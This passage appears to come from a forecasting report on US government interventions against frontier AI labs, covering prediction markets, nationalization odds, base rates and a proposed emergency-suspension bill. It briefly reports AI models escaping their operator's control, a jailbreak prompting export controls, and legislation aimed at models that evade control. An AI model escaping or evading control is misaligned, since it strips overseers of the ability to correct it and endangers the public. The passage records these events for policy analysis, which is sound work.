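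That figure is low mostly because little time is left. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and FutureSearch considers a rehearing unusually plausible. But granting one would only cancel the three judges' ruling, leaving the designation in place. The full court would then have about six months to take written arguments, hold a hearing and decide, and a comparable recent case took about that long just to reach the hearing. A settlement also looks unlikely, partly because government contracts bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company has little reason to concede much.

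Sentinel gave a 72% chance of a reversal by the end of 2027, and that forecast is still unresolved. A judge has struck down one designation and an appeals court has upheld the other, so "the designation" in the question is now ambiguous, a problem that could not have been foreseen on 2 March.

### No question on the June directive

Before 12 June, no forecasting site appears to have had an open question on whether the US government would order a lab to withdraw or block a model. This is hard to confirm, because the sites host many thousands of questions and anyone can write one on Manifold. The markets on the directive that are easy to find all opened after it was issued.

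The nearest earlier question concerned a Chinese company. In 2025 Polymarket asked whether a US ban on DeepSeek's models, covering most Americans, would become enforceable by 30 June. The market drew 534 traders and $162,000 in volume, according to Polymarket Explorer (2025), a site that displays the exchange's data, so traders evidently considered such a ban conceivable. No ban came.

Trading on whether Anthropic would release a Mythos model by 9 June came to $1.21 million, and the release happened that day. There was apparently no market on whether the model would be recalled. If there had been, the price would probably have been only a few cents, but even that would have given the model's customers some sign of the risk.

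### Rescinded, restored, by, before

Prediction markets on when the directive would end opened on 13 June, the day after it arrived. Polymarket's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026) showed a 38% chance of rescission by 30 June, with $303 traded in total. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) reported that the price had reached 49% by 16 June, with 93 traders and $12,650 in volume.

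Traders bet more money on whether US customers would get Fable 5 back. On Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), the first prices were 14% by 15 June, 56% by 22 June and 76% by 1 July. A day later, CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) listed them at 8.5%, 59.5% and 78.5%, with volume up to $147,000. The later prices imply that, if the model was still offline, its daily chance of return was about 11% in the week after 15 June and 7% over the next nine days. Traders therefore expected either a quick fix or a long wait. Kalshi traders put the chance of a return at 58% before 1 July and 74% by 10 July, according to *Prediction market traders speculate Anthropic will restore access quickly to AI model*.

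Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. The results of the contracts, as their wording implies, were these:

| Question | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored by 22 June (Polymarket) | 59.5% on 15 June | No | 0.35 |
| Restored before 1 July (Kalshi) | 58% in mid-June | No | 0.34 |
| Restored by 30 June (Polymarket) | 41% on 24 June | No | 0.17 |
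| Rescinded by 30 June (Polymarket) | 49% on 16 June | Yes | 0.26 |
| Restored by 1 July (Polymarket) | 78.5% on 15 June | Yes | 0.05 |
| Restored by 10 July (Kalshi) | 74% in mid-June | Yes | 0.07 |
| Restored by 17 July (Polymarket) | 88% on 24 June | Yes | 0.01 |

The contracts on "before 1 July" and "by 1 July" look nearly identical but ended in opposite results, as did those on "rescinded by 30 June" and "restored by 30 June". A forecaster who fully understood the dispute and expected it to end at the close of June could have scored well or badly depending on the contract's wording. Overall, traders in mid-June were somewhat too optimistic. They thought Fable 5 would more likely than not be back by 22 June, but it returned nine days after that.

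Anthropic might also have restored service to Americans without any change in the directive, which covered only foreign nationals, if it had found a reliable way to check nationality. That possibility is a good reason for restoration to be priced above rescission, as it was on the nearest comparable dates.

Polymarket Explorer's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026) shows that relief for selected companies did not count as rescinding the ban, so Commerce's decision of 26 June to let some government organisations use Mythos 5 did not resolve the market. A written post by President Trump on his own social network would have been enough. On Manifold in February, by contrast, a post by the Secretary of War had not been enough to establish a designation.

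On 24 June, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) put the chance of restoration by 30 June at 41%, and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) put the chance of restoration by 1 July at 65%. Together, these prices implied a 24% chance of a return on exactly 1 July, the day it happened. If the chance of a return had been the same every day, the extra day would have added about 5 points. The gap might have reflected insight, or even inside knowledge, but the market was so thin that the gap is poor evidence of either. The contract for 30 June had seen about $40 of trading in the previous 24 hours, and a single small order could have moved its price several points.

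Confidence fell just before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Orrery recorded a contract that ran until 3 July at 99% on the afternoon of 1 July, up 74.9 points in a day, which implies about 24% on 30 June. Four days before the controls were lifted, Lutnick had written of "significant progress" in the talks. Officials choose when to announce, and outsiders who have seen nothing happen for two weeks tend to expect that to continue.

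A forecasting question copied from June might not capture a repeat of the June order. In a later forecast on the availability of Anthropic's models, FutureSearch notes that the company has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only to vetted American organisations, and could now probably keep Fable running for US customers under a new export control. A market on whether Americans still had access would then resolve as if there had been no new order, even though every customer abroad had lost access.

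## How likely do forecasters think a government takeover of an AI lab is?

Forecasters have put the chance that the US government will take over an AI lab at a few per cent to nearly 50%. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as a takeover. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because most won't resolve until 2028 or later.

### A workshop on who will build advanced AI

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the most careful exercise on this question, a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and two large AI companies. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe the workshop in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*.

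The participants forecast who would build the first AI system to reach AIR-10, the level at which a system speeds up leading AI research teams' work on algorithms and new model designs tenfold. In principle, researchers could test for AIR-10 by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which team produced which.

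The organisers asked forecasters for the probability that a government-led project builds the first AIR-10 system, assuming that someone in the US builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, acquired the finished model and was free to deploy it. The power to halt a company's training run was not enough, and neither was a law requiring the company to hand over a copy.

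The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Participants first gave their own probabilities and reasons in private. They then saw each other's responses under pseudonyms, looked at data on past inventions, discussed their differences and gave final answers, which the organisers averaged. The protocol does not push people towards a consensus, and few participants changed their estimates much. First answers explained about 90% of the variation in final answers. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that the average change was also small, so the group did not make a large shift together.

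The average forecast was 34%. Professional forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster. Those ranges averaged 11% to 61%, so participants thought better information could change their answers a lot.

| How the government gets the first AIR-10 system | Average forecast |
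|---|---|
| It coordinates two or more labs | 14% |
| It signs a contract with one private company | 9% |
| A government lab builds the system from start to finish | 4% |
| It nationalizes a company partway through the project | 4% |
| It legally compels a company to build the system | 3% |

The workshop's probabilities for nationalization and legal compulsion add up to 7%, but this total leaves out some ways the government could take control of a lab. If the government seized a company before the final project began, the result counted as a government lab. A seizure after training had finished did not count at all, although two participants thought officials were more likely to act then, once they had seen impressive results. A company that signed a contract under heavy pressure counted as a willing contractor.

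The 34% is also conditional on AIR-10 arriving in the US by 2035. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of that should put the chance of a government-led AIR-10 project by then at about 24% (0.7 × 0.34). That figure excludes any takeover of a lab that isn't building AIR-10.

### Base rates from 23% to 78%

The data on past inventions covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes. Government-led projects had produced 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% of ambitious scientific projects and 78% of very expensive projects. With equal weights, the organisers' statistical tool gave 59% (range 21% to 88%). Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, though the group's forecast still ended well below 59%.

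These base rates depend on how researchers classify each case. For example, private inventors built the first aeroplane, but aircraft makers worked largely for the government during the Second World War. *Will the US government control the first AGI?*, another study of base rates, uses only a rough definition of control. The workshop's data also included no cases of nationalization, so they are better evidence about government sponsorship than about seizure.

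Four participants argued that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Four expected officials to prefer supporting private companies. But three thought fear of China would push the government to act. If AIR-10 now looks closer than it did during the workshop, the first argument suggests a figure below 34%, though a government could still take over a lab after AIR-10 arrives.

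### Small moves on the forecasting sites

Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% in October 2025, with 82 forecasters, and at 23% on 4 June 2026, with 111. The forecast rose even though less time remained before the 2029 deadline. With a constant hazard rate, it would have fallen to about 16%. The implied rate instead rose from about 0.07 to 0.10 takeovers a year.

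The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 seems to have had little lasting effect on the odds of a takeover, even though Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Manifold's market *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* stood at 23% in September 2025 and again in April 2026, according to a later copy of the page. The probability may have jumped and fallen back in between. A small effect would make sense, because excluding Anthropic moved the government further from running it.

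Kalshi traders gave higher odds that the government would take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. The contract traded at 37% on 18 March, according to the price tracker PredictMarketCap. Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, shows it falling from 43% to 34% on 16 April and returning to 43% two days later. Only 419 contracts had been traded in total, worth about $170 at 40 cents each, so those swings don't show that opinion changed.

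The Metaculus figure of 23% dates from eight days before the June export control directive, so it can't reflect that order.

### The same word, different criteria

Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most detailed rules. "Hard" nationalization requires the government to acquire a majority of the ownership and votes, or to exercise comprehensive control, for example by making all staff federal employees and appointing the executives. "Soft" nationalization requires measures from at least two of three lists:

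- Management, such as two board seats with votes or permanent government liaisons inside the company.
- Operations, such as licences for large training runs, approval of every foreign customer, or federal cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's usual ones.
- Finance, such as special shares with a veto, more than 25% of the votes, or compulsory profit-sharing.

One measure from a list is enough for a lab to count as softly nationalized, so a lab subject to strict cybersecurity rules and a profit-sharing scheme could qualify. The 78% forecast for soft nationalization therefore partly measures how likely forecasters think regulation is.

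Other Manifold markets define a takeover differently. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* requires that the government be able to override the board and executives on core decisions, and excludes ordinary regulation and contract enforcement. The market on Anthropic or its major technologies requires dominant, but not necessarily complete, managerial authority. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires only "ownership or control".

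The last column below converts each forecast into a constant hazard rate, to allow for the different deadlines.

| Question | What must happen | Deadline | Forecast | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, any lab, "soft" | Measures from two of three lists | 1 January 2030 | 78% (September 2025) | 0.35 |
| Manifold, any lab, "hard" | Majority ownership and votes, or comprehensive control | 1 January 2030 | 47% (September 2025) | 0.15 |
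| Kalshi, any private AI company or project | Operational control | Before 2030 | 40% (April 2026) | 0.14 |
| Metaculus, any US AI company or project | Control | Before 2029 | 23% (June 2026) | 0.10 |
| Manifold, a major lab | Ownership or control | Before 2029 | 23% (September 2025) | 0.08 |
| Manifold, Anthropic | Power to override its leaders | End of 2027 | 14% (April 2026) | 0.09 |
| Manifold, Anthropic or its major technologies | Dominant managerial authority | Before 2030 | 23% (April 2026) | 0.07 |

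After adjusting for deadlines, the takeover forecasts range from 0.07 to 0.15 a year, and the soft nationalization forecast is much higher, at 0.35. Some of the remaining differences are probably noise. The market on government power to override Anthropic's leaders had only four traders, and its rate for that one company nearly equals the Metaculus rate for all US AI companies combined.

The odds within a single market can also be hard to reconcile. In January 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of hard nationalization at 21% for OpenAI, 25% for Anthropic, 19% for Google DeepMind, 30% for xAI and 39% for some other AI firm. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be 80%, but the price for "any company" was 45%. Perhaps traders expected the government to take over several labs together or none, but it is just as likely that none of the seven traders had checked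 whether the prices were consistent.

Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* resolves yes if leading news networks or the government call an event a nationalization, so the result depends on how journalists use the word. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applied it to proposed minority stakes in AI companies, which would fall far short of the ownership test for hard nationalization.

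### Control without a takeover

Some researchers expect the US government to gain control of AI labs through a growing set of partial measures, with full ownership as a last resort. They think officials worried about national security mostly want to know what the labs are building, keep certain models away from rivals and use the best models themselves, all of which they can do through inspections, licences and contracts. Such measures are much cheaper than buying a lab, often rest on existing law and leave the lab's staff and investors in place. As officials grew more worried, they would add further measures, until regulation and nationalization became hard to tell apart.

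The cost of ownership supports this argument. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, nearly a hundred times the $8.9 billion the government paid for a tenth of Intel. If the government seized a lab without paying, it would face legal challenges. A workshop participant also warned that employees might resign in protest.

Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit too. None of the ten abrupt interventions since March 2023 gave a government ownership or management of a frontier lab. For 18 days, the June directive came close to meeting one of Manifold's operational measures, government approval of every foreign customer, but it covered only two of Anthropic's models.

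The government has also taken stakes in technology firms, usually small ones. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent for a $2 billion quantum computing package that included minority stakes in GlobalFoundries, Rigetti and D-Wave, according to FutureSearch. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies; Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes an early proposal for leading labs to put 5% of their shares into a government vehicle, perhaps modelled on the Alaskan fund that pays residents a dividend from oil money. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

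A 5% stake gives the government money and some influence, but normally not the power to dismiss a chief executive. A special share can give more power with almost no ownership. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the President veto certain company decisions. A similar share in an AI lab would satisfy Manifold's finance list, but a 5% stake alone would not.

Traders had not expected such talks with AI labs. In December 2025, Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* gave a 10% chance of a stake that large by the end of 2026. Traders might have disputed whether even a completed 5% deal counted, because the market's creator would not include shares that the government held as a partner in a fund. The odds on Anthropic were higher but unstable. Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* (2026)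 reports that they fell from 26% to 16% in three days in May. On 10 June, FutureSearch gave a 20% chance of a stake of any size in Anthropic by January 2027, although it thought the company was not in talks.

### Where the partial-control argument is weak

The argument is hard to refute if every new rule counts as a step towards control, so it needs a stated threshold. Manifold's lists are one attempt to set one. Forecasters have not always rated partial measures as more likely than outright control. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) stood at 10% in June 2025, half the figure that Metaculus users gave for outright control a few months later, though the veto question closed a year earlier. One possible reason is that a formal veto, unlike an export control letter, would probably need a new law.

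Partial measures also haven't accumulated steadily, since Commerce withdrew the June directive and a judge struck down one of Anthropic's two designations. Officials may keep imposing and withdrawing measures without gaining lasting control of any lab.

Five workshop participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Partial measures such as licences and reporting rules leave the training runs and model weights with the company, which might not satisfy a President who believed a rival was about to overtake the US.

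The government could also take ownership of a lab that fails financially. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes public ownership if investors stop supporting the two companies. Owners of a failing lab might welcome a buyer, so the government would have less need to seize anything. A forecaster who considers only national security will overlook this possibility. The workshop's definitions would also exclude it, unless the purchase led to the first AIR-10 system.

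### Using forecasts that nobody can score yet

The lack of a takeover so far barely helps to choose between these forecasts. If the rate had been 0.07 a year since March 2023, the chance of seeing none by December 2026 would be about 77%. At 0.15 a year, it would be 57%. The lack of a takeover therefore favours the lower rate by only about 1.35 to 1, and each further year without one will add only a little more evidence.

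The estimates can still support decisions that would be the same across the whole range. If a policy group thinks planning for a government-run lab is worthwhile when the chance exceeds 5%, most of the estimates support planning. If its threshold is 30%, the answer depends on which definition it uses and which forecasters it trusts, and averaging the figures would hide that. Anderson-Samways and Delaney recommend preparing for both government-led and private development, which is sensible given a range of 11% to 61%.

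A 23% chance of a takeover before 2029, spread evenly from June 2026, is less than 1% a month, so the forecasts help little with timing. They are also a poor guide to whether customers will lose access to a model, since a government could take over a lab and keep its products running, or cut off foreign users without owning any shares.

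## How can a forecast of the next intervention be built, and where does it break down?

A forecaster can estimate the probability of the next abrupt intervention by taking a base rate from past cases and adjusting it as warning signs appear, then estimate what form the action would take and how long it would last. This gives a usable yearly probability that rises sharply after a public threat. But the probability will still be very low just before an action like the June 2026 export control directive, which came with no public warning. The rates and probabilities below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

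### Step one: count interventions per lab-year

A lab-year is one lab watched for one year, so five labs over three years make 15 lab-years. A simple estimate of the hazard rate is

λ = (events + 0.5) / lab-years

The extra half event, a statistical convention called the Jeffreys prior, keeps the rate above zero when nothing has happened yet, as was the case for formal US actions against American labs at the start of 2026. With no events in 15 lab-years, the rate is (0 + 0.5)/15 = 0.033 and the chance of an intervention is about 3% a year. One event in 15 lab-years raises the rate to 0.10 and the chance to 9.5%. Four events in 20 lab-years give a rate of 0.225 and a chance of about 20%.

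Applying this to the record requires choosing a definition and a starting date. Five American labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) account for about 18.5 lab-years from late March 2023 to early December 2026. This is a slight overcount because xAI had barely formed as a company at the start. Each cell gives the number of events and the chance that an average lab faces at least one in a year.

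| What counts as an event | Since March 2023 (18.5 lab-years) | Since January 2025 (9.5) | 2026 only (4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US order that takes a released model away from users | 1 event, 8% | 1 event, 15% | 1 event, 28% |
| Any formal US action against a lab | 2 events, 13% | 2 events, 23% | 2 events, 42% |
| Formal US actions and the GPT-5.6 request | 3 events, 17% | 3 events, 31% | 3 events, 53% |
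| All of these and foreign blocks on a lab's chatbot | 5 events, 26% | 4 events, 38% | 4 events, 62% |

The same short history supports estimates anywhere from 8% to 62%. The 2026 column is the least reliable, because anyone who picks that window already knows that most of the events fall inside it. January 2025 is easier to defend as a start date, since a new US administration took office then. A reasonable single starting estimate for formal US action is 23%, but with only two events, the 90% range runs from about 6% to 44%.

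An average also hides differences between labs. Both formal US actions targeted Anthropic. Counting each lab separately since January 2025 gives Anthropic a 73% chance of a formal action within a year and each of the other four labs a 6% chance. Neither figure is very believable, because two events are too few to show that one lab is ten times as exposed as the rest.

A compromise is to pull each lab's rate toward the group average by treating that average, 0.263, as if it came from five extra years of observing the lab. Anthropic's rate becomes (0.263 × 5 + 2)/(5 + 1.9) = 0.48, or a 38% chance, and the other labs come out at 17% each. The choice of five is a judgement. It should be smaller, which moves the labs further apart, for a forecaster who reads the June directive as part of a feud with Anthropic, and larger for one who reads it as caution about powerful hacking tools.

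### Step two: update on warning signs

A yearly figure has to become a monthly one before news can change it. A rate of 0.225 a year gives a chance of about 2% in any one month. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears before an action than at other times. A probability of 2% is odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. If a sign has a likelihood ratio of 30, seeing it raises the odds to 0.0204 × 30 = 0.61, which is a probability of 0.61/1.61, or about 38%.

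The first column of numbers in the next table roughly follows the ten known cases. The second is guesswork.

| Sign | Seen in the month before an action | Seen in any other month | Likelihood ratio | 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official sets a deadline and names a penalty | 12% | 0.4% | 30 | 38% |
| The press reports a planned or drafted order | 20% | 1% | 20 | 29% |
| A public incident, such as a data leak | 30% | 5% | 6 | 11% |
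| A rival supplier accepts terms that the lab refused | 10% | 2% | 5 | 9% |
| A major model launch | 50% | 25% | 2 | 4% |

The low ratio for incidents is consistent with cases such as OpenAI's in July 2026, when the company disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped. Within days, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). No known emergency order against OpenAI followed.

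Multiplying several ratios together is valid only if the signs are independent, and they usually aren't. Multiplying the ratios for a deadline (30) and a rival's acceptance (5) gives 150, which would raise a 2% probability to 75%. But in February 2026 the same Pentagon campaign produced both the ultimatum to Anthropic and xAI's acceptance of the "all lawful uses" clause. Once a forecaster knows about the ultimatum, the rival's deal adds much less than a factor of five.

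The absence of warning signs is also weak evidence that no intervention is coming. In three of the nine cases with a measurable warning time, there was no public inquiry, leak or threat before the intervention. If warning signs are absent before a third of interventions and in 95% of ordinary months, their absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.35, which lowers a 2% forecast to about 0.7%. This method would therefore give a forecast of about 0.7% just before one intervention in three.

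### How often governments carry out a threat

Nobody has counted the threats against AI labs that were never carried out. The nearest large record is in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, for which Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) assembled 1,412 cases of governments threatening or imposing sanctions to change another country's policies. They searched newspaper archives and indexes, researched each candidate case and had coders classify the written summaries. To count as a threat, a statement only had to say that sanctions were possible and identify the offending behaviour. The 16 February report that Hegseth was close to designating Anthropic would probably have met that standard.

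| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sanctions imposed | 845 (60%) |
| Threat only | 567 (40%) |
| – target gave way or settled | 262 |
| – government backed down, stalemate or unclear | 305 |

The last row is 567 minus 262. At most 60% of the threats were carried out. The true share is lower because some of the 845 began with sanctions, without an earlier threat. If a quarter did, the share is 634/(634 + 567), or 53%.

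That figure includes both targets that yielded and targets that held out. Excluding the 262 that gave way or settled, governments imposed sanctions in 845 of 1,150 cases, or 73%. The same allowance for unthreatened sanctions lowers the share to 68%. A government that threatens a firm probably follows through more often than not if the firm refuses.

Countries are an imperfect stand-in for companies. Nearly half of the cases were trade disputes, and a newspaper search misses threats that officials made privately. The cases are also not all independent, because 71 of them are threats the United States made from 2000 to 2005 to get countries that had joined the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution. Morgan and Bapat have corrected a few coding errors, so the counts may shift a little.

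Even with those problems, the record is a useful check on the likelihood ratio of 30. A sign would have to be about 74 times more likely before an action than at other times to raise a 2% prior to 60%. So either public ultimatums are rarer in quiet months than the table assumes, or governments follow through less often with companies than with countries.

The Pentagon dispute shows what the two kinds of evidence would have added. After Anthropic refused on 26 February, a forecaster might have put 60% on some penalty, a little under the range for targets that hold out. The Pentagon's questions to contractors pointed to designation, so splitting that 60% two to one would give designation 40% and the Defense Production Act 20%. The Brier score on designation would have been 0.36, compared with 0.71 for the traders who said 16%. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because anyone who picks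 a two-to-one split today knows the outcome.

How a government handled past threats also affects whether the next target yields. Peterson (2012), in *Sending a Message*, studied American sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000 and found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give way when the United States had recently backed down from a threat. There was weaker evidence that carrying out a threat makes the next target more willing to yield. If this second finding holds for companies, the Pentagon's action in February made other labs more likely to concede quietly.

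The cost of the penalty probably matters as well. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* found that threats work much better when they would cost the target more. Anthropic earns little from government contracts, so it could afford to refuse the Pentagon. Losing every foreign customer would cost it far more, and in June it complied and negotiated. A forecaster might therefore expect threats of designation to end in action fairly often, and threats of export controls to end more often in a private concession. This inference is tentative because bargaining theories of sanctions have often done poorly in tests.

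### Step three: form and duration

The ten cases contain ten formal measures, counting the two designations of Anthropic separately and excluding the request to OpenAI. The cause of each measure's end is a better guide to its duration than the wording of the order.

| What ended it | Measures and time in force |
|---|---|
| The company met the government's or regulator's demands | Grok in Malaysia, 12 days; Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 18 days; ChatGPT in Italy, 28 days; DeepSeek in South Korea, about 70 days |
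| A court suspended it | Section 3252 designation, 23 days |
| A promise of licences | Nvidia's H20, about three months |
| No end on record | Zhipu's Entity List entry; DeepSeek's block in Italy; the ban on Meta's purchase of Manus; section 4713 designation |

Half of the measures had ended within about 70 days. The most useful question on the first day is whether the company can and will make a specific change that would satisfy the government. Zhipu had no such change to make, because the government objected to its role in Chinese military research.

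Sanctions on countries last much longer. Morgan and colleagues found that 49.4% of cases ended within a year and 75% within 2.7 years, with an average duration of 2.43 years. Part of the gap arises because they count an abandoned threat as over only after a year without news. The rest is probably real, since a country can't settle a dispute by patching a safeguard in two weeks.

A customer can turn these lengths into an expected loss. Of the five cases in which users lost access to a chatbot or model, three lasted about 19 days on average, one lasted about 70 days, and one, DeepSeek in Italy, has no end date. Counting the Italian case as a year gives an average of about 99 days. With an 8% yearly chance of an order that removes a model, the expected loss is about 8 days of access a year, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the Italian case. A bank deciding how much to spend on a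 backup supplier should therefore give more weight to the possibility of a long ban, even though a short one is likelier.

### Questions by instrument, and conditional questions

Most arguments over the 2026 markets came from a single vague word, such as "designated" or "restored". Writing one question per legal instrument avoids much of this, because each instrument produces its own kind of document or announcement. For one lab over the next 12 months, the set might look like this:

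| Instrument | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Export control order | Will the Commerce Department require a licence before the lab can serve some group of users with a released model? | The letter, or a company statement or filing |
| Supply chain designation | Will an agency notify the lab of a designation under section 3252 or section 4713? | The notice, or a court filing that quotes it |
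| Defense Production Act | Will the government order the lab to accept or prioritise a contract? | The order, or a company statement |
| Foreign block | Will a regulator outside the US stop the lab's chatbot from serving local users? | The regulator's announcement |
| Informal request | Will the lab say that it delayed or narrowed a launch because the government asked? | The lab's statement |
| Anything else | Will any other government measure cut off the lab's customers for a day or more? | A panel named in advance |

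Pairing five labs with six instruments gives 30 questions, which is a small load for an AI forecaster. The main benefit is that the set covers interventions whose triggers nobody foresaw. For example, a forecaster could ask whether Commerce might use its licensing power on a released model without imagining that Amazon researchers would find a jailbreak. The set also allows a consistency check, since the probability of at least one of these interventions can't be lower than the highest single probability or higher than the sum of all 30.

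Conditional questions separate what a government will do from what the lab will do. For a public demand, the chance of a penalty is

P(action) = P(refuse) × P(action if refused) + P(yield) × P(action if yielded)

In late February, traders gave Anthropic a 14% chance of complying with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon would penalise a refusal 60% of the time and compliance 2% of the time, the chance of a penalty is 0.86 × 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.02, or 52%. A lab that faces the same officials but refuses only one demand in ten has an 8% chance of a penalty. The second lab's forecast is lower because it complies more often, so the low number isn't evidence that the government is friendly to it.

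In a current example from December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The useful question to forecast is whether a developer with no auditor by the deadline will receive a formal government order by the end of March 2027. This deadline has no announced penalty, so it is a weaker sign than Hegseth's ultimatum, and a ratio of 30 would be far too high.

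Few people trade in conditional markets because these markets usually return the stakes if the condition isn't met, so traders may tie up their money for nothing. Tournaments and AI forecasters are a more realistic source of conditional forecasts because they don't require stakes.

### Where the forecast fails

Interventions are hardest to forecast when a few officials decide in private. BIS sent the June letter without an interagency review, so few people could have leaked it. There may also have been very little deliberation to detect. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the episode apparently surprised the government, which then improvised with powers that gave the company no due process. If officials did not know on 9 June what they would do on 12 June, even skilled outside forecasters would have had little warning. The yearly rate of interventions remains predictable,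 much as an insurer can price fire risk without knowing which house will burn. Officials also leave traces when an action needs preparation, as the Pentagon did when it questioned contractors, but an export control letter needs hardly any preparation.

Forecasts can also go wrong when a firm complies without a formal order. OpenAI agreed to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names the government had seen, which chief executive Sam Altman called "bad news". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to Axios reporting quoted by the Center for American Progress. A question on formal orders against OpenAI would have resolved as no, and a forecaster who had put 30% on it would have lost points, even though the government had delayed customers' access to the model. The "informal request" question catches such cases only when the company talks about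 them.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a lab would face a 50% chance of a penalty if nobody published anything, but every 10 points in a published forecast frighten it into concessions that lower the chance by 4 points. Publishing 50% then makes the true chance 30%. The forecaster can solve for the number that will still be right after people have read it:

p = 0.50 − 0.4p, so p = 0.36

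A published forecast can remain accurate after people react to it if they react gradually. But if a lab ignores any forecast under 30% and concedes completely at 30% or more, no published number is accurate, because a forecast under 30% leaves the risk at 50% and one of 30% or more cuts it to 10%. This effect is probably small, because few officials or executives seem to consult prediction markets before a decision. A warning that leads a lab to settle also does some good, even if the forecast turns out to be inaccurate. A forecaster who worries about provoking officials can give the number privately to the customers who need it.

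In a thinly traded market, one person may be able to move the price with $40. Such a price shouldn't replace a base rate, but it can still inform the forecast. One way to combine the two is to take a weighted average of their log odds. If the contract is priced at 40%, the base rate is 10% and the market gets a quarter of the weight, the combined forecast is about 15%. The market's weight should rise with the amount of money traded and the number of separate traders.

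The remaining problem is that governments keep finding new methods. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use for problems such as guessing how many species a survey has missed, gives a rough measure of this. It puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at about the share of past events whose kind has appeared only once. Among the ten cases, four were blocks on chatbots by regulators and two were export licence requirements imposed by private notice. The other four were each the only one of their kind: an Entity List entry, a ban on an acquisition, a supply chain designation and an informal request about a launch. That gives about a 40% chance that the next intervention will be of a type new to the AI industry. Treating Malaysia's block on Grok as different from the privacy cases raises the estimate to 50%.

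The estimate depends on how one sorts ten cases, so it is only a reason not to rely on a short list of questions. Forecasters can still anticipate some interventions that would be new to the industry. For example, a Defense Production Act order against a lab would be new, but Hegseth has already threatened one. The catch-all question covers the interventions they can't anticipate, and giving it 1% for every lab is probably too low.

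### Would the bills before Congress lengthen the warning?

As of early December 2026, the US government has no specific procedure for blocking dangerous frontier models, but three proposals would give it that power. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) notes that even for the voluntary testing process Trump set up in June, the government will use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. Outsiders therefore can't tell which launches will interest officials.

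The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, has the most detailed procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition covers a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

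The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, then replace it with a final order, which would require written findings.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Deadline for giving Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for a ruling on that request |
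| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | Latest date on which a final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

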